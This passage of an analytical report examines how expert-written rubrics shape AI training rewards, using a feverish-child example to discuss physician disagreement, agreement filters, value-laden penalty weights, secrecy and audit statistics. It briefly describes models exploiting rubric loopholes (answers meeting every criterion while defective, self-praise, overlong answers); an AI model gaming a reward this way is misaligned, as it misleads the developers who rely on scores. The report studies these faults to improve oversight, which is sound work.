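| Record the spread (60% of the penalty) | 0.59 | 0.58 | The reasons behind each view |

A majority vote makes training favor D, while deleting the disputed criterion makes it favor C by a wide margin. Recording the spread of the physicians' opinions leaves the two almost level. Those opinions are the same in all three cases, so whoever chooses how to handle the disagreement strongly influences what the model learns.

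**Adding context** makes sense when physicians disagree because they are missing a fact. If the parent mentions that the child is drinking and playing, some of the four may change their minds. But parents often leave out such details, and a model trained only on complete messages won't learn to ask for them. A developer could keep both versions, using the incomplete message to judge the model's questions and the complete one to judge its advice.

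The evidence for resolving disagreements by rewriting the disputed criterion is discouraging. Rewriting can make grader models agree more with each other without bringing them closer to human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), a language model rewrote the parts of a rubric on which five grader models disagreed most. On news summaries, the grader models then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. Rewriting randomly chosen parts had much less effect on agreement among the grader models. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved. The experiment didn't test whether clearer wording helps human experts agree with each other.

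Discussion lets one physician point out a danger that the others missed, which a vote can't do. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labeling, describes research on hate speech in conflict zones, where disagreement could reach 71% and local experts needed to talk to bring out context that a single label couldn't capture. But the group may adopt the opinion of its most senior or confident member, so experts should write down their own verdicts before they talk.

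A majority vote is cheap, but it needs at least three people. When two physicians disagree and the vendor asks a third, the third physician's opinion alone decides the matter. The result also depends on who votes. In one study that Munir and colleagues cite, changing the make-up of a hypothetical jury changed 14% of the verdicts on whether comments were toxic.

Models can pick up the majority's preferences. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that three hate-speech classifiers sided with the majority on about 70% of disputed posts, and that none of the changes it tested closed the gap.

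Dropping disputed items makes the rest look more reliable. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, had four experts judge 190 items, and they split two against two on 26. The researchers left those 26 out when they checked the grader model, which agreed with the majority on 78.0% of the other 164. That figure doesn't cover the hardest items, though these had no majority verdict to compare the model with.

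*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that a grader model scored 0.93 on items where all five people agreed, but 0.755 where no verdict had a majority. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

**Recording the spread** of experts' judgments keeps the most information. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend it for medical benchmarks, so that researchers can tell a wrong answer from one that a minority of physicians would accept. It may also help in training. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) cites 2021 studies in which models trained on the full range of labels did better than those trained on a single combined label.

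Those models learned to predict labels, however, and reinforcement learning works differently. Suppose 60% of experts prefer one treatment and 40% prefer another, and the model earns a reward of 0.6 for recommending the first and 0.4 for the second. Training keeps making the first recommendation more likely, much as it would if a majority vote set the rewards, rather than teaching the model to recommend the second 40% of the time. Recording how much experts disagree mainly helps when a response has to meet several criteria, because a disputed criterion then counts for less than one that everyone accepts.

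Another way to preserve different views is to put them all in the rubric. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), Fu, Yang and colleagues had a language model write criteria in five roles, including a user, a domain expert and an educator. They removed only exact duplicates and left in criteria that might conflict. A small model trained on these rubrics scored 3.4 points higher on difficult HealthBench conversations than one trained on the best single-role rubrics. The same language model played all five roles, so the conflict was much milder than in a real dispute between physicians, but the result suggests that a rubric can contain some tension and still be useful for training.

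### How a demand for agreement removes contested matters

PRBench's objectivity rule reduces random error in the reward by excluding criteria that graders interpret differently. But a low agreement score doesn't show whether a criterion is badly written or is well written but about something the profession disputes.

The strictest rule keeps a criterion only if every grader agrees on every answer. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, calculated how many criteria this would remove by accident. If $K$ graders each make independent mistakes with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that they agree on all of $M$ answers is:

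$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)^K + \varepsilon^K\right]^M$$

If three graders each judge 15 answers and are wrong only 5% of the time, about 10% of the criteria are kept. The formula doesn't account for how useful a criterion is, so good criteria are dropped at the same rate as poor ones.

Chen and colleagues proposed a gentler filter. At its strictest setting, it kept a criterion if the graders, mostly language models, agreed on at least about 80% of answers. On financial questions that called for a decision, this kept 286 of 624 criteria, and agreement (kappa) with the reference verdicts, which also came from language models, rose from 0.85 to 0.97. On legal criteria with human verdicts, kappa rose from 0.604 to 0.743.

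Some of that improvement is automatic, because removing disputed criteria leaves the easier ones. On the legal criteria, agreement among graders was also only weakly correlated (0.127) with whether they matched the human verdicts. The filter may therefore have deleted many criteria that were difficult for the grader models but that lawyers would have wanted.

In *Autorubric*, language models disputed 27.9% of verdicts on criteria that required critical analysis, compared with 21.5% overall and 14% to 15% on criteria that required a list or more depth. A filter based on these verdicts would probably remove more of the criteria that need the most judgment than of those that reward lists.

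In the fever example, a filter could easily remove the criteria on asking about warning signs and on needless emergency visits, since HealthBench's physicians disagreed most about these kinds of criteria. The remaining three criteria are worth 14 points, and Answer D earns all 14. A version of D that also asked about warning signs would get the same reward, and so would a version that sent the child to the emergency department for no reason, so training would no longer favor any of these answers over the others.

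This doesn't make the model neutral. It still has to answer when a parent writes, and its answer will depend on its earlier training or on side effects of the remaining criteria. Experts would have excellent agreement on the rubric, but the developer would have no control over how the model handles the two decisions that matter most to the family.

Pressure to agree can also affect experts' judgments before anyone deletes a criterion. Munir and colleagues describe data workers who hide their own views and guess what the client wants, because they might not be paid otherwise. An expert contractor whose vendor tracks agreement has a similar incentive. If several contractors make the same guess, their answers look like genuine agreement.

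A better use of an agreement score is to decide which criteria to review. An expert can then rewrite or delete the vague ones, and keep the clear but contested ones with a smaller weight and a note about the dispute.

### Noise or information

Whether to average experts' verdicts depends on why they disagree. On one view, each criterion has a correct verdict, which every expert reports with some error, so averaging more verdicts brings the result closer to the truth. The best evidence for this view is that experts disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases. Contractors working against a deadline may not be any more consistent.

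On the other view, a split verdict shows that the case is ambiguous or that competent people have different standards. Munir and colleagues argue strongly for this and call the idea of annotators as "noisy sensors" a fallacy. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* provides more specific evidence that people who labeled the same post differently often highlighted much the same words as their reason, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. They had evidently read the post carefully, but drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places.

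*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work on everyday reasoning in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone couldn't explain it. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found enough reasonable disagreement among three experts to advise against treating expert labels as the truth. It instead compares how closely a model agrees with the experts to how closely the experts agree with each other.

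Most of this research is about offensive language, empathy and ordinary sentences, where nobody can look up the right answer. In professional work, some questions have a right answer and others depend more on judgment. A physician who accepts the wrong dose of a fever medicine has made a mistake, but deciding whether a lawyer's memo is too cautious is much more like deciding whether a post is offensive.

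Agreement rates can't show whether experts disagree because of careless grading or because of real differences in professional taste. Patwardhan and colleagues reported that GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practicing lawyers which of two pieces of legal work was better, and a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others in 66.2% of cases. The lawyers generally saw different versions of the work, which would lower agreement even if they had identical standards.

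The HealthBench results don't fit either view neatly. Physicians did not disagree more where medicine was genuinely uncertain, as we would expect if that uncertainty were the main cause. Carelessness alone wouldn't explain why missing context mattered so much. A plausible explanation is that physicians filled in the missing details differently. One might picture a child who is hot but playing, and another a child who is limp and refusing to drink. Each verdict would be reasonable for the child that physician pictured. If so, their disagreement reflects missing details in the task rather than a dispute about medicine.

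A developer could check whether a disagreement between physicians is noise by showing them the disputed cases again a few weeks later, without their earlier verdicts, and asking what they assumed about the patient. If a physician reverses the verdict for no clear reason, the disagreement was probably noise, and averaging is appropriate. If two physicians stand by different verdicts because they assumed different facts, the task needs more context. Borgohain and Mariathas consider repeat grading the highest priority for future research, and limiting it to disputed cases would reduce the cost.

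Without such a test, it is safer for a developer to store every verdict with its reason, because the developer can calculate a majority later but can't recover discarded opinions. Some physicians will also assume the same facts, stand by their verdicts and still disagree, for example about how many needless hospital trips are worth accepting to catch one dangerous infection. Collecting more verdicts won't resolve this difference in values.

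## Value judgments inside the rubric, and who has the final say

Competent pediatricians should agree on what dose of fever medicine would poison a two-year-old. Their training doesn't settle as firmly how many families should spend a night in an emergency department so that doctors catch one more dangerous infection. A physician who writes a rubric has to answer that question too, because they must set a numerical penalty for a needless emergency visit.

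In the earlier example, Answer C, which sends the child to the emergency department unnecessarily, scored 0.46 with a penalty of -8, behind Answer D at 0.58. If another physician sets the penalty at -2, C earns 17 of 24 points, or 0.71, and overtakes D. Training then favors C, even though the medical facts are the same.

### What medical knowledge can settle

A simple model separates the medical part of the decision from the rest. Let $p$ be the chance that the child has a dangerous infection, $M$ the harm of missing it and $N$ the harm of a needless visit. Sending the child in does less expected harm when:

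$$p > \frac{N}{N + M}$$

Research and experience can supply $p$, the effects of an untreated infection, and how long families wait. But someone still has to decide how many needless visits are as bad as one missed infection. If the answer is 200, the child should go in when the risk exceeds about 0.5%. If it is 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Two physicians who chose these different answers would give a parent opposite advice even if they agreed that the child's risk was 0.3%, and neither would have made a medical error.

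Ordinary weights can't express ratios like these. On PRBench's scale, the harshest penalty (-10) is only ten times the mildest (-1). Suppose a model trains on similar-looking messages from parents, some of whose children turned out to be seriously ill. With a penalty of 10 for each missed infection and 1 for each needless visit, it would score highest by advising parents to keep children at home unless the risk exceeded 1/11, or about 9%, a threshold few pediatricians would accept. Experts can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which children need a visit and scoring the answer against that decision, which then contains the value judgment. In the fever rubric, the value judgment is in the words "without a reason", since the physician decides what counts as a reason.

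Borgohain and Mariathas report that three language models, by majority vote, classed about 70% of HealthBench's consensus criteria as value judgments.

Physicians disagree about factual criteria too. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, looked at 5,105 HealthBench cases in which two physicians judged whether an answer was factually accurate. By their counts, the two disagreed in 1,258 cases, or 25%, slightly more than the rate for HealthBench as a whole. Better evidence can resolve a disagreement about a fact, but not one about whether -8 was the right penalty.

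### Preferences that become criteria

In almost any answer to a worried person, more caution means less reassurance. A list of alarming signs may help one parent act in time but send another to the hospital three times in a week. Borgohain and Mariathas quote HealthBench's researchers, who named risk tolerance and perceived severity among the reasons physicians disagree.

The client's wishes may conflict with the expert's advice. In a case that Kaul and Khurshid discuss, a patient with repeated pancreatitis declined two diagnostic tests because of the discomfort. The doctors tried a drug without the test results, and the pancreatitis resolved. One physician might write a criterion requiring the tests before treatment, while another might reward an answer that respects the patient's refusal.

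Users sometimes ask for something that can't be done well. Fu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A rubric written from a single point of view gave 3 points for listing all the companies. The rubric that combined several roles gave 3 points for admitting that this was impractical and setting a narrower scope. Most analysts would probably prefer the second rubric, but it lets the model replace the user's request with a different one.

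Rubric writers can easily forget third parties, who are affected by the answer but didn't write the request. A needless emergency visit loses the family a night's sleep and lengthens the wait for everyone else. A physician who counts only the family might set the penalty for recommending one at -2, while one who runs a crowded department might set it at -8. The parent may also have a shift to work and ask whether the child can go to daycare tomorrow, where other children could catch the virus.

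Completeness competes with brevity, and rubrics usually favor completeness. The clearest evidence comes from *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case. Physicians from leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded their answers. On average, the answers met 34% of the criteria. The best model, GPT-5.2, met 52% across the whole benchmark, even though its grader was stricter than the physician graders.

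The physicians may have left out things they should have said, but it seems at least as likely that they stopped when they thought they had said enough, and that the rubrics require more than a good doctor would include. The researchers had also dropped cases on which models did well, which probably left the stricter rubrics. They then used the physicians' average as a minimum, so an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria gets no credit on the benchmark's main measure.

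A more thorough answer isn't necessarily more useful. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) found that physicians wrote higher-scoring treatment plans after seeing an AI's output, but warns that the gain may partly reflect more thorough documentation. In real care, a pharmacist or a follow-up visit often catches what a plan leaves out. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for response length, so its designers, not the physicians who wrote the criteria, decide how much weight to give brevity.

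Zheng and colleagues gave every criterion the same weight, which is also a value judgment. They acknowledge that equal weights don't reflect how serious different errors are. An answer can lose as many points for a missing disclaimer as for a missing instruction about when to call an ambulance.

**Fear of liability** can push experts toward advice that is easy to defend. Kaul and Khurshid explain that following a clinical guideline may protect an American physician from a malpractice claim, though not following one isn't by itself malpractice. They worry that answers based on guidelines will be "merely defensible rather than accurate". A physician used to that threat may reward an answer that says "see a doctor" in cases where they would tell a friend to wait until morning.

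Developers have their own legal worries. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists OpenAI's public rules for its models, including one on providing information without giving regulated advice, and marks that rule as one that companies building products on the model can change. One product could therefore give a parent a direct answer about a dose, while another suggests consulting a professional.

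### Place and population

The right penalty for a needless visit also depends on where the family lives. The nearest emergency department may be ten minutes away and free, or it may be half a day away and cost a month's wages. Local law and custom affect other criteria, such as who may consent to treatment and how bluntly a doctor should discuss a bad prognosis.

ClinConsensus is the most detailed attempt to build such differences into rubrics. In China, 141 physicians wrote its 2,500 cases, which cover 36 specialties. They based the criteria on the case, guidelines and local practice, and added shared criteria such as fairness, communication and compliance with Chinese regulations. Zheng and colleagues say that anyone using the benchmark in another health system or language should first validate it again.

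The study doesn't show how much location matters, because no physicians from other countries wrote rubrics for the same cases. The model rankings don't show this either. GPT-5.2, an American model, came first, ahead of the Chinese medical model Baichuan M3. That might mean a generally capable model can adapt to local practice, or that the main grader, GPT-5.1, favored a model from its own family. A second grader, trained on Chinese physicians' verdicts, had two of the same models in its top three.

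*InclusionMed* (2026), a project to evaluate medical AI for a wider range of people and settings, found larger gaps. It screened 388 candidate benchmarks, kept four, and added a private one of its own. It sorted these five by whose needs they represent and what ability they test, and they filled only three of the nine categories in the resulting grid. None is in the row for patients and the public, where the question about the feverish child would belong.

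HealthBench, which tests how models answer patients' questions, reached the shortlist, but the researchers dropped it because its scores no longer separated the models well. The project set out to be inclusive but still had to work largely with American standards of care, because at least three of the five benchmarks the researchers kept rely on American material: patient records from Stanford, case reports from Massachusetts General Hospital and administrative work in the US health system.

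Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues in Kenya make the most direct criticism of HealthBench on these grounds. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (2025), they argue that the benchmark relies on physicians' opinions instead of the strongest clinical evidence, and so risks turning regional biases and individual habits into a standard. They also point to sparse coverage of neglected tropical diseases and conflicts with the guidelines that clinicians follow in poorer countries.

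### Physicians' opinions or published guidelines

Mutisya and colleagues propose linking each criterion to a specific version of a published clinical guideline. Criteria with stronger evidence would be worth more points. A "contextual override" would handle cases where the general rule doesn't fit, and patients' outcomes would eventually feed back into the scores.

Linking a criterion to a guideline is a good idea because readers could then check the criterion without trusting its author. Weighting criteria by evidence is more doubtful. There may be excellent trials of a medicine that brings a fever down slightly sooner and none on asking whether a child is drinking, but asking matters far more to the child's safety. The proposal is also untested. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the Kenyan researchers worked only from public documents, without access to a model or computing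 power, and ran no evaluation.

Physicians' opinions and guidelines overlap heavily. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark than the one the Kenyan team criticized, and found that about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts or decisions matched a passage in a guideline or similar authoritative document. Large studies that Kaul and Khurshid cite found that physicians follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time in everyday practice.

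These percentages measure different things, and some of the gap surely comes from doctors with outdated knowledge. But Kaul and Khurshid suspect that experts rely on documents when they grade in the abstract and leave out what they have learned from patients. They also cite a study in which physicians appeared less likely to follow guidelines when treating their own families. If they are right, a developer that pays for clinical judgment may often be getting paraphrased guidelines that were already available for free.

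Experts add the most when guidelines are out of date, conflict or don't cover the case. One of Kaul and Khurshid's examples is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure who had trouble keeping up with her medicines. Her physician realized that one drug was causing the swelling that another was meant to treat, and so replaced the first, lowered the dose of the second and simplified the schedule. OpenEvidence, a service for doctors that cites guidelines, recommended raising the dose of the second drug and adding two more. Guidelines seldom cover drugs prescribed to treat the side effects of other drugs, or patients who don't take what their doctors prescribe.

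Official drug labels have similar gaps. The label for the drug in the pancreatitis case didn't cover that use. When Kaul and Khurshid told Google's Gemini to treat the label as the truth, it wrongly accepted that the drug would be ineffective. After they attached the published case report, it chose the correct answer. These cases show that relying on documents can fail, but not how often, because Kaul and Khurshid picked them to make a point.

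Guidelines also go out of date, because updating one means reconvening many experts. In another of their examples, OpenEvidence followed 2018 guidelines and ignored more precise laboratory measurements already in the patient's record.

Conflicts between guidelines may be the hardest problem for anyone who wants to replace opinion with documents. *Beyond the Benchmark*, a post by Qhala, the Kenyan organization behind the critique of HealthBench, cites a study that found frontline health workers in Kenya using more than 90 clinical guidelines. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI* used a single reference, BMJ Best Practice, and its researchers concede that it may differ from national guidelines and local practice. Somebody has to choose the guideline, and that person's opinion shapes every criterion based on it.

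Kaul and Khurshid would rather rely on neither, and want developers to train and test models on what happened to treated patients. Such data would improve the estimate of $p$, the child's risk, but couldn't determine how much a missed infection matters compared with a needless visit. Kaul and Khurshid accept that people are the final judges of empathy, social norms and ethics.

The sensible default for factual criteria is to cite a current local guideline where one exists and let the expert depart from it with a written reason. For criteria that depend on value judgments, citing a guideline can make a preference look like a factual finding.

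### Who can overrule the author

In a recruiting pitch titled *Education & Training Expert*, Mercor tells prospective contractors that "Your standards and expertise become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against". Other accounts describe many more people with a say.

In Mozibox's *AI as a Toy or a Tool?*, a physician who has worked on three Mercor projects explains that every task is reviewed by another physician and then by a "super reviewer", also a physician, before a further layer of quality control. This keeps most of the decisions within the profession, but someone who never saw the original case may have set the number in the final rubric.

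The experts' instructions come from outside their profession. The hackajob advertisement *AI Rater Guidelines Writer (Linguist / Instructional Designer)* is for a job that could lead to a placement at a leading AI company. The person hired would turn the program's specifications into instructions and rubrics for fields including law, finance and insurance, and revise them until raters can apply them without asking for help. The advertisement mentions working with subject experts, but the role is for a specialist in language or teaching. A lawyer on such a project would follow rules that a linguist had written to meet a developer's specification.

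Some managers leave experts very little room for their own judgment. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler graded a model's responses from 1 to 5 and explained each grade. According to *I Work in Hollywood*, the project's manager was a 22-year-old graduate, and contractors had to copy their explanations word for word from the scoring guidelines because original wording might confuse the model. Copied explanations can't show the developer that an expert thought the guidelines were wrong.

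The developer's own standards have leaked in at least one case. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes instruction guides for contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wants and rate several responses. According to one guide, "An excellent response should understand the user's intent, provide helpful and accurate assistance". The guide also calls for a clear, natural and suitably warm style. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. According to Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, a Vietnamese summary of the report, one contractor found that the guidelines kept changing and were sometimes hard to reconcile.

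In Project Lily, OpenAI defines excellence before the contractor reads the first message. Much of this is reasonable, since a developer should be able to tell a contractor who enjoys flattery not to reward it. But the project covers ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show what OpenAI tells physicians who write medical rubrics.

Public rules rank above the project guides. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and includes a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. When OpenAI published the first version in 2024, *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* described it as guidance for the people who rate responses. If a physician's criterion contradicted those rules, the rules would presumably take precedence, though no published document describes such a case.

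The developer also controls how the score is calculated. It could double every penalty as a safety measure without asking the physician, which would lower Answer C's score from 0.46 to 0.13. It can also add criteria, as Meta did, or discard the rubric. Contractors seldom learn what happened to their work, so an author who was overruled usually doesn't know to object.

### Secret rubrics and public standards

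A column in Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), likens writing rubrics to designing the bar exam for lawyers. The comparison is fair in terms of skill, but the bar exam is more open. Law graduates know who sets it and which subjects it covers, while the contractors in the column work under strict non-disclosure agreements.

| Source of the standard | Who decides | What outsiders can usually see | How they can object |
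|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Officials and appointed members of the profession | Rules and many disciplinary decisions | Consultations and appeals |
| Guideline panel | Experts chosen by a professional society or health body | Recommendations and the evidence cited | Published criticism or a rival guideline |
| Court | Judges and sometimes juries | Hearings and judges' written reasons | Appeals |
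| Training rubric | Expert contractor, reviewers, vendor and developer | Usually nothing | No formal route |

Public standards have many faults. Guidelines typically take years to write, whereas an AI developer may want its data within a week. Professions may protect their own incomes, and courts usually act only after someone has suffered harm. These institutions also don't always agree. Kaul and Khurshid point out that clinical guidelines aren't legally binding even as a minimum standard of care, and that courts have refused to treat drug labels as one.

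Someone who disagrees with a published rubric can see what its standard is and argue against it. Researchers could make the Kenyan critique, for example, only after OpenAI had published HealthBench. Nobody outside OpenAI can write a similar critique of the rubrics it trains on.

The *Model Spec* is the closest thing OpenAI has to a public standard, but its general rules about honesty and harm don't specify how many points a rubric should deduct for a needless emergency visit. OpenAI invited comments on the first version but didn't say whether or how it would use them.

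### Should paid experts decide?

There is a good case for letting experts make these judgments. Someone has to set the penalty, and the realistic alternatives are the developer's engineers, raters without medical training or another language model. A pediatrician has at least seen both kinds of mistake, the missed infection and the healthy child kept overnight in a hospital. Physicians and lawyers also weigh such risks every day, under ethical codes that engineers don't share. They can respond to a particular case in ways a guideline can't, and review by colleagues removes some personal quirks.

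The case against giving rubric writers the final say concerns authority more than competence. Knowing how often fevers are dangerous doesn't entitle a physician to decide how much worry or expense other families should accept. In a clinic, a parent can explain the circumstances, refuse the advice or find another doctor. A rubric writer never meets the parent, who doesn't know that anyone chose a penalty, and that one choice may influence the answers given to a very large number of families. Rubric writers are also a narrow group, recruited mainly in rich countries, and many can't risk arguing with a vendor.

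Some objections to the experts are objections to the system they work in. An expert bound by a confidentiality agreement can't publicly explain a rubric weight, and an expert can't defend a criterion that the developer has quietly changed. Hiring better experts would solve neither problem.

The easiest remedy is for authors to write down why they chose each important weight. If an author writes "-8, because needless visits delay care for sicker children," a reviewer can examine that claim, and a developer can see that it may not apply in a town with an empty clinic. They could also tell whether the author was thinking of the family, other patients or a lawsuit. This would take a few minutes per rubric, though authors under pressure might invent a respectable reason afterward.

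Patients and clients could write part of the rubric. Physicians would decide which signs are dangerous and which dose is right, and parents would help decide how heavily to penalize a needless visit. Fu and colleagues got encouraging gains from combining several roles played by a language model, but real parents would disagree with each other more than those roles would. Parents who volunteered might also be unusual, for example because they had lost a child to a missed infection, and they would need clear information about the risks before choosing a penalty. Even so, they would bring knowledge that the physician lacks, since they are the ones who have to find a babysitter at midnight and pay the bill.

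Professional bodies could set acceptable ranges for the most serious trade-offs. Their members can vote out their leaders, and each body's name would be on the ranges it set. But these bodies are slow, most represent one country, and a medical society has an obvious interest in models advising people to see a doctor. Such a body would be more useful for a short list of decisions, such as when a model must recommend emergency care, than for the thousands of ordinary criteria.

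Publishing rubrics would help with all of these. Developers have good reason to keep test rubrics secret, so that models don't train on them. For rubrics already used in training, the main concern is that competitors would copy expensive work. The ClinConsensus researchers took a middle course by releasing the rubrics for 900 of the easier cases, with 27,000 criteria, and sharing the rest with non-commercial researchers on request. A developer could reveal even less and still be open to challenge. If it published only its penalties for needless referrals and missed emergencies, with its reasons for them, a pediatrician in Nairobi could dispute the numbers without seeing the tasks.

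## Checking the experts' work, and letting models draft it

Outsiders rarely see training rubrics, so vendors and developers have to find the mistakes themselves, and few describe how they do it. The table lists checks in a sensible order. Several of them appear in published benchmarks and research on rubrics.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training and trial tasks | Authors who misunderstand the rules | Carelessness that starts after the trial |
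| Automatic checks of form | Missing weights, duplicates, criteria that every answer meets | Well-written criteria that are wrong |
| A second expert answers the task or edits the rubric | Factual errors, unclear requests, missing criteria | Opinions that the two experts share |
| Test items with known verdicts | Careless or confused graders | Errors in the known verdicts |
| Adjudication | Errors that divide the experts | Errors on which they agree |
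| Random audit | A high rate of faults in the batch | Rare faults, and any that the auditor overlooks |
| Correction after training | Loopholes that the model visibly exploits | Harm that nobody looks for |

A mistake that everyone on the project shares can pass through all seven steps. Suppose every physician involved thinks a good answer gives parents a list of fifteen warning signs. The criterion is clear, the second expert approves it, answers that meet it score well on the test items, and the trained model writes longer lists. A parent who couldn't find the one important sign among fifteen would notice the problem, but the process doesn't include any parents.

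Published expert rubrics also contain ordinary faults. For *Rubricon*, a study from the data vendor Handshake AI, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) read many of these rubrics before choosing which to use. They dropped one benchmark's chemistry tasks because the criteria were vague or hedged and had inconsistent rules about numerical precision.

### How the checks work

In a useful trial, a new author writes a rubric for a task for which the vendor already has several answers of known quality. If the rubric ranks a dangerous answer above a safe one, a trainer can point to the criterion responsible. But a candidate who knows it is a trial may spend three hours on the rubric and only one hour on similar work later.

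Automatic checks can test more than a rubric's form. In *Rubricon*, software grades five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one, then deletes any criterion that the weaker model's answers meet more often than the stronger model's by over 10 percentage points. Tkachenko and colleagues designed this for rubrics written by models, but they suggest it could also refine rubrics written by people.

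The check assumes that the stronger model's habits are better. Suppose the stronger model sends the feverish child to the emergency department unnecessarily in three of its five answers, while the weaker model never does. The stronger model would pass a criterion that rewards avoiding needless visits 40% of the time, and the weaker model would pass it every time. The software would delete the criterion, even though it detects the habit the physician wanted to correct.

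A second expert finds more omissions by writing their own list before seeing the first expert's. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of answers. For each request, two people separately wrote a rubric without seeing any answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping only the criteria with consensus and removing anything subjective or inessential.

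If a criterion appears in only one list, it may be unnecessary, or the other author may have forgotten it. A rule that keeps only consensus criteria drops it in either case. The reviewer could instead ask the other author whether they left it out on purpose, which would take a minute and keep a criterion about a danger that only one person noticed.

Test items with known verdicts work only if there are enough of them. A grader who is wrong 20% of the time has about a 21% chance of judging at least 18 of 20 items correctly. With 100 items and the same 90% pass mark, that chance falls below 1%. The known verdicts are also somebody's judgment, so an expert who disagrees with them for a good reason will look careless.

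A vendor can also look for loopholes in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms that the defect is serious, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses points. In one example, a rubric that checks only for the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but puts it in Asia.

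After up to seven rounds of this, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics straight from the model and 74.0% for the best competing method. Training on them gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Because models play every role, the method finds only defects a model can detect. A vendor could find more by showing the bad answers to a physician and asking what else is wrong with them.

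Some faults appear only during training. Meta's two extra criteria, against self-praise and unfinished answers, were added to correct such faults. When He and colleagues removed them, the model again tended to produce odd remarks and overlong answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a way to automate these corrections. During training, a language model compares answers from the model being trained with those of a control model and writes new criteria based on the differences. The rubric can then change as the model develops new habits, but the expert who approved the original criteria may never see the additions.

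### Eleven physicians and 100 tasks

Liu and colleagues describe their review of PhysicianBench in unusual detail. They started with 185 electronic consultations and chose cases that needed at least two steps of reasoning and several kinds of patient data. A language model helped draft each task's instruction, a summary of the correct solution, and checkpoints, which work like criteria. The 100 finished tasks have 670 checkpoints.

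Eleven physicians then reviewed the drafts with a checklist. They judged whether the instruction was clear, whether the medical reasoning was sound, and whether the solution left out anything a competent clinician would address. They also looked for recommendations that could harm the patient and for values that didn't match the record. They had to give a written reason for any unfavorable verdict.

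A language model turned the physicians' comments into specific edits. For each edit, the model recorded the comment that prompted it, the original and revised text, and a reason for the change. Physicians approved or rejected the edits one at a time, and each rejection led to another revision. A review took about 20 minutes, and tasks needed at least two rounds on average.

The log is the best feature of this process, because it lets anyone with access trace a change back to a physician's comment. The choice of reviewers is more open to question. Eight of the eleven practice internal or hospital medicine, and the others are a cardiologist, an emergency physician and a psychiatrist, although the tasks cover 21 specialties, with ten tasks each in endocrinology and hematology. Liu and colleagues reply that a specialist had already settled the clinical question in the original consultation, so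 the reviewers only had to check that the task reflected that answer faithfully and hadn't become unsafe.

That is a reasonable division of labor, but it has limits. One task concerns a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands produce too little cortisol. Her treatment depends on whether the problem is in the glands or in the hormonal signals that control them. Claude Opus 4.6 attributed it to the glands because of a high laboratory value and recommended a drug she didn't need. An internist can confirm that the checkpoints match the endocrinologist's opinion, but deciding whether another endocrinologist would accept a different plan takes more specialized knowledge and probably more than 20 minutes.

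Some checkpoints are computer programs that verify, for example, that the model ordered a certain drug within a set dose range. A physician could easily approve the description of such a check without realizing that the program rejects an equally good alternative.

### What a clean audit proves

In a random audit, an expert examines a sample of finished rubrics closely. Suppose that 3% of the rubrics in a large batch are faulty. Each rubric in the sample has a 97% chance of being sound, so the chance that an audit of 50 finds no faults is:

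$$(1 - 0.03)^{50} = 0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$$

The vendor would therefore get a clean result 22% of the time. In a batch of 10,000 rubrics, about 300 faulty ones would then go into training, having passed the quality check.

| Share of faulty rubrics | Chance that an audit of 50 finds none | Audit size for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 3% | 22% | 99 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |

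Put the other way round, a clean audit of 50 rules out, with 95% confidence, only fault rates above about 6%.

These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every fault. An auditor who misses half of them would find nothing in 47% of audits at the 3% rate. Auditors are likely to overlook missing criteria, which are much harder to notice than wrong ones.

Faults also tend to cluster, since an author who misunderstands a rule will probably break it every time. If one author wrote 3% of the batch, a random audit of 50 rubrics has the same 22% chance of including none of that author's work. Auditing two or three rubrics from every author would catch these repeated faults more reliably than a larger random sample, but the vendor still needs the random sample to estimate the overall fault rate.

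An audit can measure disagreement as well as faults. *Autorubric* reports a second round of labeling for 50 of its 100 test conversations, in which agreement with the original labels (kappa) was 0.69.

### What the pay rewards

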